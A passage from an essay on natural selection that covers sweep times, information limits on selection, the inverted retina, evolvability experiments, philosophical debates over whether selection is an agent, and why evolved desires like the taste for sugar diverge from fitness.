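For an allele that does spread, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of $1+s$ each generation. It has to go from about $1/N$ to about $N$, where $N$ is the size of the population, so the time is

$$T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

With $s = 0.03$ and $N = 100{,}000$, this comes to about 770 generations. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes would take eleven days, while humans would take nearly 20,000 years. A population five times as large needs only about 110 more generations, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. *Sweeps in time* uses the formula $2\ln(2Ns)/s$, which gives about 580 generations. This estimate is lower because alleles that escape early loss have usually multiplied faster than average at the start.

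The wait for the right mutation can be longer than either figure. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation occurs about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that does is nearly 1,700 generations.

### How much information selection can add

Several researchers have tried to put a general limit on this search, in bits per generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half a population has blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only blue, the population has gained one bit by the measure Robert Worden introduced in 1995. If each pair of parents has $n$ offspring, of which two on average survive to breed, Worden's limit is $\log_2(n/2)$ bits per generation, or one bit for a pair with four young. The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached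 a similar limit in 1961, and Yudkowsky also put the limit for a mammalian gene pool at one bit per generation in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Shuffling the parents' genes makes the children's fitness vary by on the order of $\sqrt{G}$. If the less fit half die before breeding, average fitness rises by a similar amount. With a hundred million positions, the gain could be as many as 10,000 bits per generation, compared with about one bit without sex.

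Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, replies that the effects of genes on fitness do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is closer to a product than to a sum. He also objects that measuring MacKay's information requires already knowing which state of each position is the good one. Worden is right about enzymes, but he goes too far in calling the additive model irrelevant to every living species. Many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, and for these a sum can be a fair approximation.

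Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain much of the disagreement. They compare how a population would probably evolve with selection and without it, and define information as the difference between the two, $D$. If selection settles $m$ letters of DNA completely and leaves the rest to chance, it has added $2m$ bits, since there are four possible letters. They prove that the gain in one generation is at most

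$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g \hat w_g \log_2 \hat w_g$$

where $x_g$ is the frequency of genotype $g$, $\hat w_g$ is its fitness divided by the mean, and the angle brackets denote an expected value. The factor $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when both parents are subject to selection. $C$ measures how unequally genotypes reproduce, and is one bit if half the population breeds equally and the other half not at all.

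The early limits were close to $C$ alone, whereas this one is larger by a factor of the population size. A population can approach it only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection, such as letting only carriers of one allele breed, yields as little as one bit per unit of $C$, because much of its effect is to speed up a change rather than make it more certain. With an effective population of 10,000 and $C$ at 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this ever happened, since some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains. Still, a limit of one bit per generation follows from particular assumptions and is not a general law. The choice of measure also remains open. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes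 another, partly to cover selection between groups.

### The backward retina

A process that can only modify what already exists ought to leave traces of its history, and the standard example is the human eye. Light has to pass through several layers of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it. The nerve fibres start on the inner side and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes the blind spot. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes an eye whose light-detecting cells point towards the light. A human engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single redesign, but Yudkowsky argues in *An Alien God* that no single mutation could do both, and that an animal with only half the change would be blind.

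The vision scientists Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson (2022) question whether the inverted layout needs correcting, and argue that it has many benefits. For example, it can save space, which matters most in small eyes. The layers in front of the light-detecting cells may also do less harm than they seem to. Researchers shone light of 27 colours through guinea pig retinas and found that it travelled to these cells in narrow columns instead of scattering evenly, as one of them explained in Scientific American.

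Some of the other evidence is harder to interpret. Many nocturnal animals have a mirror-like layer behind the retina, which makes their eyes shine at night and gives the cells a second chance to catch the light. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) reports that this layer evolved dozens of times in vertebrates, and suggests that it makes up for the inverted layout. But a mirror would help in the dark whichever way the cells faced. Birds have no blood vessels in the retina, which keeps the path of the light clear. Quanta Magazine's *How the Bird Eye Was Pushed to an Evolutionary Extreme* (2026) reports that the inner part of their retina uses no oxygen and gets its energy by a much less efficient process. This could be an ingenious solution or an inefficient workaround for a bad layout.

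Anyone who calls the retina badly designed has assumed what it is for. Nerve cells in the path of the light are a fault if an eye should catch as much light as possible, but they may be a reasonable compromise if it should fit good vision into a small head. An observer cannot tell from the eye alone how to weigh these aims. Defenders of the layout face a similar difficulty, since finding benefits in it does not show that selection favoured it for those benefits. Baden and Nilsson themselves say that these benefits might never have been exploited had the eye started off the other way round, so the starting point has to be explained by history.

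Several researchers are trying to reconstruct that history. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) examines whether the inversion was an unavoidable result of how the eye formed. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* traces the retina back to a light-sensitive organ in the middle of the head. Nilsson, Baden and their colleagues have published a detailed scenario, which Zimmer (2026) describes in the *New York Times*. If the eye inherited its layout in this way, the layout is weak evidence about what the eye is for. The argument that selection lacks foresight does not depend on the layout, because it follows from how mutation and selection work.

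### Convergence and contingency

Octopus and human eyes are both built like cameras, with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had no eye this complex, so the two designs evolved separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. It also happens within the vertebrate eye. *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye* finds that three kinds of retinal blood vessel appeared and disappeared several times in different lineages, each time with a matching change in the thickness of the retina.

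The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that rerunning the history of life would produce very different results. His fellow palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris answered with long lists of convergences, which are impressive but include only successes. To know how reliably selection produces camera eyes, for example, one would also have to count the lineages that could have used one but never evolved it. The answer also depends on how finely one describes the result, since octopuses and humans both evolved camera eyes, but the light-sensitive cells in their retinas face opposite ways.

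Bacteria allow a more direct test. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations. It also regularly freezes samples so that researchers can revive earlier generations. All twelve populations became fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. By generation 50,000 they were growing on average about 1.7 times as fast as the ancestor in direct competition. In all twelve, the cells became larger and lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar that was not in the flasks.

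The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. None of the populations used it until about generation 31,500, when one began to and its numbers rose sharply. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski wanted to know whether this took one very rare mutation, which might have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made it more likely. They revived frozen cells from different stages of the same population and let them evolve again. Citrate users did not appear among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced them significantly more often, so at least one such earlier mutation had probably occurred by generation 20,000.

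This supports Gould up to a point. The twelve populations had the same ancestor and the same food, yet only one evolved the ability to use citrate, because of mutations it happened to have picked up earlier. But in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured citrate use, and obtained citrate users in as few as 12 generations. The ability is therefore much less rare than it appeared from Lenski's experiment. How much history matters depends partly on how strongly the environment favours the result.

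By Hledík and colleagues' definition, selection has added more information to a stretch of DNA the more closely a second run under identical conditions would reproduce its sequence. By that standard, selection in Lenski's experiment had strong control over growth rate and hardly any over citrate use.

### Whether selection improves its own search

Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, but their effects depend on the genome in which they occur, and that genome has itself evolved. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation "evolvability". Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that selection can improve this capacity in much the way that a learning system improves with experience. Training a neural network on many examples changes its connections so that it can handle new examples that resemble the old ones.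 Selection similarly changes the strength of the connections in networks of genes that influence one another. If the environment keeps presenting similar problems, this process may lead mutations to produce variants that suited past conditions, and sometimes new combinations of them, without requiring a mind or any information about the future.

Computer simulations support this. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025) found that populations of self-copying programs became more evolvable in changing environments, and did so in more than one way. There was less evidence from living things, and Wagner (2022) noted that there were few relevant experiments. Some evidence came from Lenski's bacteria. Akst reported in *Evolvability, observed* that in one population, the strains that eventually took over had at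 first been less fit than rivals that later died out, but had more potential to adapt.

The most direct test so far is *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), a three-year study by Barnett, Meister and Rainey. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two forms that thrive at different times. One makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other makes no cellulose and thrives once the mat is there. The researchers started each lineage from a single colony of one form, let it grow for three or six days, and looked for colonies of the other form. If they found one, they used it to start the next round. If not, they counted the lineage as extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. Each round began with only one form, so every switch needed a new mutation.

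The experiment had four groups of eight lineages, each group with a different founder. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with broken DNA repair took over, and mutation rates across the genome were 300 and 350 times as high as before. The fourth group kept its general mutation rate and made 80 switches. At first its mutations fell on many genes, and many lineages could go no further because they could not undo the last change. In time, a single regulatory gene accounted for 59 per cent of all switches, most of which came from gaining or losing copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence.

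Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so an extra seven letters scramble the rest of the gene and switch it off. Removing them switches it on again. Cells also tend to gain or lose repeats by mistake when they copy their DNA, and the more repeats there are, the more often this happens. In a gene with six repeats, such mutations were more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. Once lineages began to switch this way, the proportion that went extinct at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

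No step in this history had to be taken for a later benefit. Before the repeats became important, the gene had accumulated 24 mutations, each of which had produced the switch needed at the time. Some damaged the protein, and others made up for the damage by increasing the gene's activity, eventually to 30 times its original level. This greater activity happened to make copying slips more likely, which made the repeats more likely to form.

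In a further experiment, the researchers gave 32 lineages only a day for each switch. Each lineage began with one extra copy of the sequence. Most made the first switch by losing that copy, but they could not switch back in time and were all extinct a day later. The lineages that had instead gained copies survived, and after ten switches they had eight extra copies on average. Selection removed the most common solution to the first switch only when the lineages that had used it failed to make the second.

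The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release on the study, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, says the results challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. The paper still calls natural selection blind, and Rainey told Scimex only that the mechanisms "seem to confer" foresight. His wording is more accurate. The genome carried a record of past changes, which helped because the same changes kept coming. The experimenters admit their rules were contrived, though disease-causing bacteria, which face one immune system after another, have similar repeats in their genes.

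The surviving groups also showed something like Nagel's plasticity and persistence. They met the same requirement through different genetic changes, and when one mutation damaged the regulatory gene, another restored the gene's effect. But the experimenters had chosen the two forms and removed every lineage that failed to produce them.

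## Arguments for and against treating natural selection as an agent

In Rainey's experiment, people did the choosing. Darwin explained his theory by comparing nature with breeders who decide which of their animals will have young, and the term "natural selection" preserves the comparison. Nobody makes that decision in the wild, and philosophers and biologists disagree about whether it can still be accurate to describe selection as an agent, meaning a system that one can usefully describe as using information to choose means to ends.

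### Reasons that nobody has

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since its foster parents will then bring it all the food, but the chick presumably doesn't know this. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, calls such reasons "free-floating" rationales. They explain why a behaviour exists even if no one has ever had them in mind.

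Dennett claims that selection is sensitive to reasons, although he says it has no foresight and represents nothing. For example, one enzyme prepares the amino acid isoleucine for use in proteins. It sometimes picks up a similar molecule instead and then gets rid of it, so that only about one attempt in 3,000 goes wrong. In the words of one biochemistry textbook, the enzyme "corrects its own errors". The enzyme has no concept of an error, but the ability to remove these molecules evolved because they *were* errors. He thinks that biologists who describe such cases without the language of reasons will miss what the cases have in common.

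He also thinks that treating "Mother Nature" as a designer helps biologists find out what traits are for. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg asked what would have looked symmetrical before there were buildings, and suggested another animal facing the viewer. That animal could be a predator, a rival or a mate, which would explain why fish turn towards such a pattern and prepare to flee. Braitenberg's answer is speculative, but a description of the circuit alone would not have suggested it.

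The method is less good at predicting what will evolve. Some snails have parasites that castrate them, and the philosopher Jon Ringen held that principles of good design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, disagrees, because the parasites may instead wipe out the snails and so themselves, or the two may continue as they are. Selection can only keep a useful variant that has already appeared. Dennett says that human engineers differ from selection only in degree, because some of them also adopt whatever solution occurs to them. But even a dull engineer can accept a worse prototype to get a better machine later, which selection cannot do deliberately.

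Dennett argues that if anything has original purposes, rather than purposes derived from something else, natural selection does. He imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Many philosophers would say that its only purposes are those it derives from its builder. But Richard Dawkins describes humans as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are merely derived, Dennett argues, then so are ours, and they derive from natural selection.

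One can accept this history without accepting the conclusion. In *Granny versus mother nature*, a later reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Dennett praises Darwin's theory for explaining how meaning can arise in small steps from things that have none. If meaning can arise this way, selection did not need purposes of its own to produce creatures with purposes, just as it did not need to be alive to produce living things.

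### Organisms with goals, evolution without them

Many biologists will say that organisms have goals but not that evolution does. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh, who studied biological clocks, complained that his colleagues would say a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. He proposed the word "teleonomic" for behaviour like the turtle's, so that biologists could call it goal-directed without implying that the future causes the past. Ernst Mayr later restricted the word to processes directed by a program, such as the instructions in an animal's DNA. By this definition a bird's migration is teleonomic but the evolution of its lineage is not, because a lineage contains no program for what it will become and selection only preserves what has already worked.

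Samir Okasha draws a similar line for different reasons in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He distinguishes type 1 agential thinking, which treats something evolved, usually an organism, as an agent, from type 2, which treats natural selection itself as one. He thinks type 1 can be justified if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to a single goal, its fitness. A wolf's legs, teeth and hunger all help it to survive and breed, so a biologist can sensibly ask what a wolf should do when deer become scarce.

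Even if wolves act as though they were pursuing fitness, it doesn't follow that selection was pursuing it on their behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, each defector does as well as it can against the others, so it makes sense to treat it as an agent that seeks offspring. But average fitness falls as defectors spread, and an agent trying to make the population fitter would not have favoured them. It can also make sense to treat selection as an agent but not the organism. Selection on the *t*-haplotype in mice has a clear direction while the haplotype is rare, but a mouse that carries it lacks unity of purpose.

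Anyone who treats selection as an agent therefore has to show that the changes it makes in a population serve some end, and pointing to well-designed animals is not enough. Okasha thinks this way of talking does harm because it encourages people to imagine that selection leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. Andy Gardner defends agential thinking as a kind of model, which can simplify the world and still be useful. Okasha replied that the popularity of agential thinking among biologists is poor evidence that it is useful if people find it hard to stop thinking this way.

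Wilson doubts the unity-of-purpose condition on type 1. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason destroys unity, hardly any organism has it, since conflicts between genes are common. If unity is a matter of degree, it is less clear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent and turn to its genes. Wilson adds that human beings are often at odds with themselves, yet nobody concludes that they are not agents. This seems right, and it makes Okasha's line between good and bad uses of type 1 less sharp. It does not help to defend type 2, however, because even a tolerant standard of unity requires a goal that the different parts mostly share.

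### How talk of agents can mislead

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects to both types. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) he grants that thinking about agents can help biologists come up with ideas, but says it misleads them about the foundations of their subject. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

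People easily fall into treating things as agents. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle to adults, who described what the shapes wanted. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, argues that this tendency makes explanations in terms of agents seem better than they are.

Godfrey-Smith's main example concerns genes. Dawkins argued that whatever benefits from evolution must last for a long time in the form of copies. Because genes do this and organisms do not, he concluded that genes are the beneficiaries of selection. Godfrey-Smith replies that this requirement comes from the picture of an agent with a goal, since an agent has to last long enough to reach its goal or fail. Evolution by natural selection does not need such persistence, because Lewontin's three conditions require offspring only to resemble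 their parents, which can happen without exact copying. Someone who begins by asking who benefits may therefore rule out genuine cases of evolution.

Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book contained no "parade of Bad Examples" in which such thinking had led biologists astray. Veit tries to supply some, including one from *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium that Rainey later used to study evolvability. Mutants that make no cellulose use the mat that the other cells build, and as they multiply, the mat collapses. Biologists call these mutants "cheats", which makes it natural to ask how a group can get rid of them.

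In 2010 Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might help, because they can leave a doomed mat and start new ones, somewhat as eggs and sperm leave a body. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 by comparing groups whose life cycle included cheats with groups that had to purge them. The groups with cheats became fitter. Veit thinks the idea looks almost obvious in hindsight, and that the word "cheat" had made it hard to see.

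Veit's other example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into a mound when they starve, where some of them survive as spores. One strain could make working spores only when mixed with others. In the laboratory this cheat made cooperation break down, but it then mutated into a type that could make spores by itself and outcompeted the rest. A model with only cooperators and cheats cannot represent this third type. Corina Tarnita, the biologist from whom Veit takes the example, prefers to call the cells "producers" and "non-producers".

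These are real mistakes, or at least blind spots, but they don't all count against the same thing. Both bacterial cases treat *cells* as agents, so they bear on type 1. In the first, Rainey and Kerr's correction can itself be put in terms of agents, as a claim that the cheats serve the group, and part of the trouble was that "cheat" is a term of blame. Godfrey-Smith's point about copies is more general, because it shows how the idea of an agent can bring in assumptions unrelated to blame.

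### Direction without a mind

One compromise is to replace the intentional stance with a "selection stance", which predicts evolution's outcomes without attributing beliefs or desires to it. Someone who takes this stance asks which variants are available, which of them will leave more copies under present conditions, and how they are inherited. For example, a farmer who sprays the same insecticide every year can expect resistant insects to become common, and saying that evolution wants to save the insects adds nothing to that prediction.

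The selection stance also avoids some bad predictions. If evolution wanted as many insects as possible, one would expect it to accept a small loss now for a large gain later, or to stop a selfish variant from spreading through the population. The selection stance predicts neither, because it covers only what spreads at each step. It is largely the theory of natural selection under another name, but it answers the earlier question of whether "what evolution wants" refers to anything that an account of alleles would miss. The phrase does refer to a pattern, since different mutations in different species can make insects resistant for the same reason, but one can describe that pattern without mentioning wants.

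The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea defends a stronger claim. On his field theory, a thing is goal-directed when it is guided by something larger that surrounds it. A bacterium swimming towards food, for example, is inside a cloud of chemicals that gets denser towards the source. The bacterium is persistent because the cloud still guides it after a wrong turn, and plastic because it can reach the food from many starting points. Persistence and plasticity are Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, and McShea's theory explains where they come from.

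A lineage can be in a similar position. Suppose hares live where there is always snow, and predators catch the dark ones first. Whether a population starts out brown or grey, it will tend to become white if the right mutations occur. If chance later makes a white population darker, predation will make it whiter again. The snow and the predators surround the hares and outlast any one of them. On McShea's view, this makes the lineage goal-directed, although nothing in it intends to become white.

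Mayr thinks direction must come from a program inside the thing that moves, while McShea thinks it must come from a field outside it. McShea's account fits the hares well and makes explicit that the goal depends on the surroundings staying the same. It fits the rock-paper-scissors lizards much less well, because they keep changing the field that is supposed to guide them. Even where the account works, it attributes direction only to a particular lineage in a particular place, so it gives natural selection in general no goal.

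### Fodor's objection

All these positions assume that selection can favour a trait *for* one of its effects. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor denies that a mindless process can do this.

His example is a frog that snaps at flies, but also at other small dark things that move. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog that snaps at one snaps at the other. Did selection favour snapping at flies or at small dark moving things?

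If the question is only which frogs had more offspring, the two descriptions are interchangeable, because they apply to the same frogs. But with "selected for", as with "wants", replacing one description with another of the same thing can make a true statement false. Someone may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the town's worst singer, even if they are the same person. Philosophers call such expressions intensional.

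Fodor thinks this is no problem for a human breeder. Suppose Granny grows zinnias and keeps the ones that will fetch the best price, which also happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind. If zinnias with short roots sold better, she would keep those. To say that frogs were selected for snapping at flies, one would likewise have to know what *would* have happened if flies and small dark moving things had not gone together. Fodor could think of two things that might settle this:

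- A mind might settle it, as Granny's does. But natural selection has no mind.
- A law might settle it, if there were general laws about which traits win. But Fodor thinks there are none, because success depends too much on circumstances. Being large helps some animals and makes it harder for others to escape.

Jerry Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do. He and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010).

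Dennett had objected to an earlier version of Fodor's argument by citing spandrels, the spaces left over where arches support a dome, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had used as a model for traits that are only side effects. He pointed out that there are side effects only if something else was selected for. According to Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007), Fodor answered that an architect decides which parts of a building are side effects, and that his question was how anything could decide this without an architect.

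### Causes instead of intentions

The most direct answer is that causation determines which traits were selected for. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it are fitter on average, and selection for it only if the trait *causes* them to survive and reproduce better. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, so there was selection of both traits, but there was selection for pumping alone because only pumping kept animals alive.

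Sober illustrates this with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. The toy also contains discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so when someone shakes it, only green balls reach the lowest level. Size and colour always go together, but the toy sorts by size, because a small ball painted red would still fall through. We can see this without attributing any intention to the toy.

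Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sieving flour wants the smallest pieces and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, accepts that the user decides which end of the toy counts as winning, but argues that no user can make it sort by colour. He adds that in natural selection, survival and reproduction count as winning whatever anyone thinks.

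Biologists can often test such claims by separating traits that normally go together. If two genes always occur together in the wild, a laboratory can disable each one alone, then both, and compare the results. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere, agreeing that serving whisky and ice separately can show which one makes people tipsy. The same method should presumably work for hearts.

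Blackburn (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, applies the same idea to another of Fodor's cases, whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Mountain hares change colour with the seasons, which suggests that matching helps, and that white helps only where there is snow. Tim Lewens, whose letter appeared beside Blackburn's, proposed dyeing the bears green. If they did just as well, their whiteness would probably be a side effect of having warm fur. If they did worse, one still could not tell whether whiteness or matching had helped, since green bears are neither white nor well matched to snow. Lewens thought this didn't matter, because bears match their surroundings *by* being white. One could separate the two by changing the background instead of the bears, and the hares are close to a natural version of that experiment.

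The frog is harder, but the same method helps. If someone replaces the flies with dark pellets that move the same way, the frogs will snap at the pellets and starve. They will also starve if the flies are there but never move, because they will ignore them. So each property has its own causal role. The movement of a small dark thing triggers the snap, and the food in a fly lets the frog live and breed. Selection favoured snapping because it brought in food, and favoured this particular trigger because in most ponds the trigger meant food.

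Fodor is right that past selection cannot have favoured one of two mechanisms over the other if they never differed in their effects. In a pond without pellets, a frog that could tell flies from pellets would catch exactly as many flies as an ordinary frog, so there would be no selection for the extra ability. This limits what selection can do, but it does not mean there is never a fact about what a trait was selected for.

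Sober also rejects Fodor's claim about laws. The pull of gravity on the earth depends on the position of every other body, yet there are laws of gravity, which take those positions into account. Ronald Fisher's theory of the sex ratio works in the same way. Suppose a population has 80 males and 20 females, and each female has four young. Each male then fathers one on average. A parent with four daughters can expect 16 grandchildren, while a parent with four sons can expect only four. There is therefore selection for producing daughters whenever males are in excess, as long as mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. This holds even for populations that have never existed, which is what Fodor wanted from a law. According to Leiter Reports (2010), Fodor seemed to concede in a recorded debate with Sober that biology has generalisations of this kind, but called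 them merely statistical.

### What the frog's eye tells it

Even if selection favoured snapping because it brought in food, one can still ask what the frog's eye signals to its brain. If the signal means "fly", then a pellet produces a false signal. If it means "small dark moving thing", the signal is true and the frog's mistake comes later. Fodor wanted a definite answer for mental states, but Dennett thinks there may not be one.

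Dennett compares the frog to a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and also the quarter-balboa, a Panamanian coin of the same size, weight and metal. In America the quarter-balboa counts as a fake. If the machine's owners move it to Panama, the American quarter becomes the fake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as a mistake depends on what people use the machine for, and if they have not settled that, there is no further fact to discover. Dennett says the same about organisms, so when the evidence supports two accounts of what selection "had in mind" equally well, neither is the true one.

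This limits his own comparison with a designer, because we can sometimes ask a human designer which of two purposes they had in mind, but with selection there is nobody to ask. Dennett warns, though, that even a designer's answer does not settle what the thing is for now.

Fodor and Dennett are also closer than they appear, since both think that "selected for" involves something like the judgement of a mind. Fodor infers that the phrase has no place in a theory of a mindless process, while Dennett infers that selection has a kind of judgement. Ringen had argued that biologists can explain selection-for without mentioning intentions. Dennett disagreed, arguing that in practice they cannot identify real cases without making assumptions about good design. He may be right about how biologists find out what a trait was selected for. But if Sober's definition is correct, they are discovering a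 fact about causes, which would hold even if nobody had ever thought about design.

### Selection, a thermostat, a bacterium and a person

Selection resembles an agent in some ways more than in others, which is easier to see beside three simpler or more familiar cases.

| | Representation | Foresight | Unity | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A sensor that tracks temperature | None | One set point | One response |
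| Bacterium | Molecules that track recent food levels | None, but it responds to recent trends | High, though viruses in its DNA may spread at its expense | Changes direction and can switch foods |
| Natural selection | None in the process itself | None | One criterion, but genes and organisms can conflict | Many routes, over many generations |
| Person | Beliefs about present, past and possible events | Often years ahead | Partial, with conflicting desires | Can invent new means and change goals |

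Even the thermostat has a representation that can be wrong, which selection lacks. If someone holds a candle near the thermostat's sensor, it will misread the temperature and turn off the heating in a cold room. Selection happens when one variant leaves more copies than another, without any estimate beforehand of which one will. Organisms can be badly suited to new conditions because they inherit traits from ancestors that lived in different ones, though this delay in adapting can look like acting on a false belief.

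A bacterium such as *E. coli* does not have much more foresight than natural selection. It compares the amount of food around it now with the amount a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, it keeps swimming, and if not, it soon turns in a random direction. This works because the recent past is usually a good guide to the next few seconds. The repeated sequences in Rainey's bacteria also carried a record of the past, but that record was in the bacteria's DNA, not in selection.

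Selection looks most like an agent in its flexibility. Insects have become resistant to poisons by breaking them down, by keeping them out and by changing the molecules the poisons act on, while a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. But a person whose method fails can think of another and try it the same day, whereas a population acquires another only if some of its members already differ in the right way or a new mutation occurs, and most of the insects still relying on the failed method die.

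## Why the goals of evolved creatures differ from what selected them

Natural selection produced people, who have desires, but it has none itself. It does have a selection criterion, which is the property by which a process keeps some candidates and discards others. In natural selection, variants that leave more copies become more common. Human desires don't simply repeat this criterion, for reasons biologists can explain, so knowing one isn't enough to work out the other.

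### Adaptations come from the past

In the 1980s, many researchers who studied behaviour assumed that animals and people act to maximise their fitness. The primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the varied social behaviour within a species might follow from one rule, such as "rear as many offspring as you can", applied in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, objected that this confuses evolution's supposed goal with the animal's. They argued that people make this mistake because selection looks a little like goal-seeking and some brains do contain mechanisms that seek goals.

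Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection built an animal's adaptations under past conditions, without any information about present ones. The animal behaves adaptively today only to the extent that its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors. Current selection will shape future animals, but it cannot explain the design of living ones. Elsewhere they call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", and illustrate the difference with a woman who salts her eggs. A researcher who thinks people maximise fitness will ask how the salt helps her have more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and what that mechanism did for people when salt was hard to get.

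They don't object to treating organisms *as if* they maximised fitness, as long as this is understood as a metaphor. Grafen and Gardner defend only this as-if treatment.

### A taste for sugar

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the distinction to the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce and sweetness was a good sign of them. People with a slightly stronger taste for sweet things ate more ripe fruit, survived more hungry seasons and left more children, who tended to inherit the taste, and eventually nearly everyone had it.

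People inherited a sensor on the tongue, connected to circuits that make them want more of whatever triggers it. This mechanism doesn't track how many children they have or whether food is still scarce. It works the same way in a city full of cheap ice cream, where people eat more than is good for them. Yudkowsky adds that they get fat, get fewer dates and so have fewer children. That last step is less certain than the others, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since the craving clearly persists where extra calories no longer help.

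Selection may eventually weaken the craving, but it has had little time. Suppose the craving now reduces the number of offspring people have by 1 per cent, and one person in ten carries an allele that removes it. After ten generations, or about 250 years, only about 11 per cent of people would carry that allele. By the formula given earlier, the allele would need about 2,300 generations, or nearly 58,000 years, to spread from a single new copy through a population of 100,000.

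Artificial sweeteners show that selection did not determine exactly what people want. When every sweet food was rich in energy, someone who wanted sweetness and someone who wanted energy would have eaten the same meals, so selection could not favour one desire over the other. Similarly, it could not favour a frog that tells flies from pellets in a pond without pellets. Then chemists made sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes how Yudkowsky now uses this example, in which people drink diet soda and satisfy their desire for sweetness without getting the energy that made the desire useful.

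People deliberately separated sex from reproduction with contraception. The desire for sex used to be enough to produce children, without a separate desire for them, so brains did not have to evolve to check whether sex would lead to pregnancy. Once people understood reproduction, many used that knowledge to prevent it. Contraception does not always lower fitness, because spacing births can help the children a couple already has. But people who never want children also use it, and their better understanding of reproduction has led them to reproduce less.

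### One criterion and many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people who care only about inclusive fitness are possible in principle, but that selection had no easy way to produce them. Inclusive fitness counts relatives' offspring as well as one's own. People who cared only about it would not need hunger. They would eat because they knew that starving people leave no descendants.

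Lack of knowledge is part of the reason humans did not evolve to aim at inclusive fitness itself. No one had the concept before the twentieth century, and biologists took decades more to understand how alliances or costly displays can increase it. Someone who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without this knowledge would have done badly.

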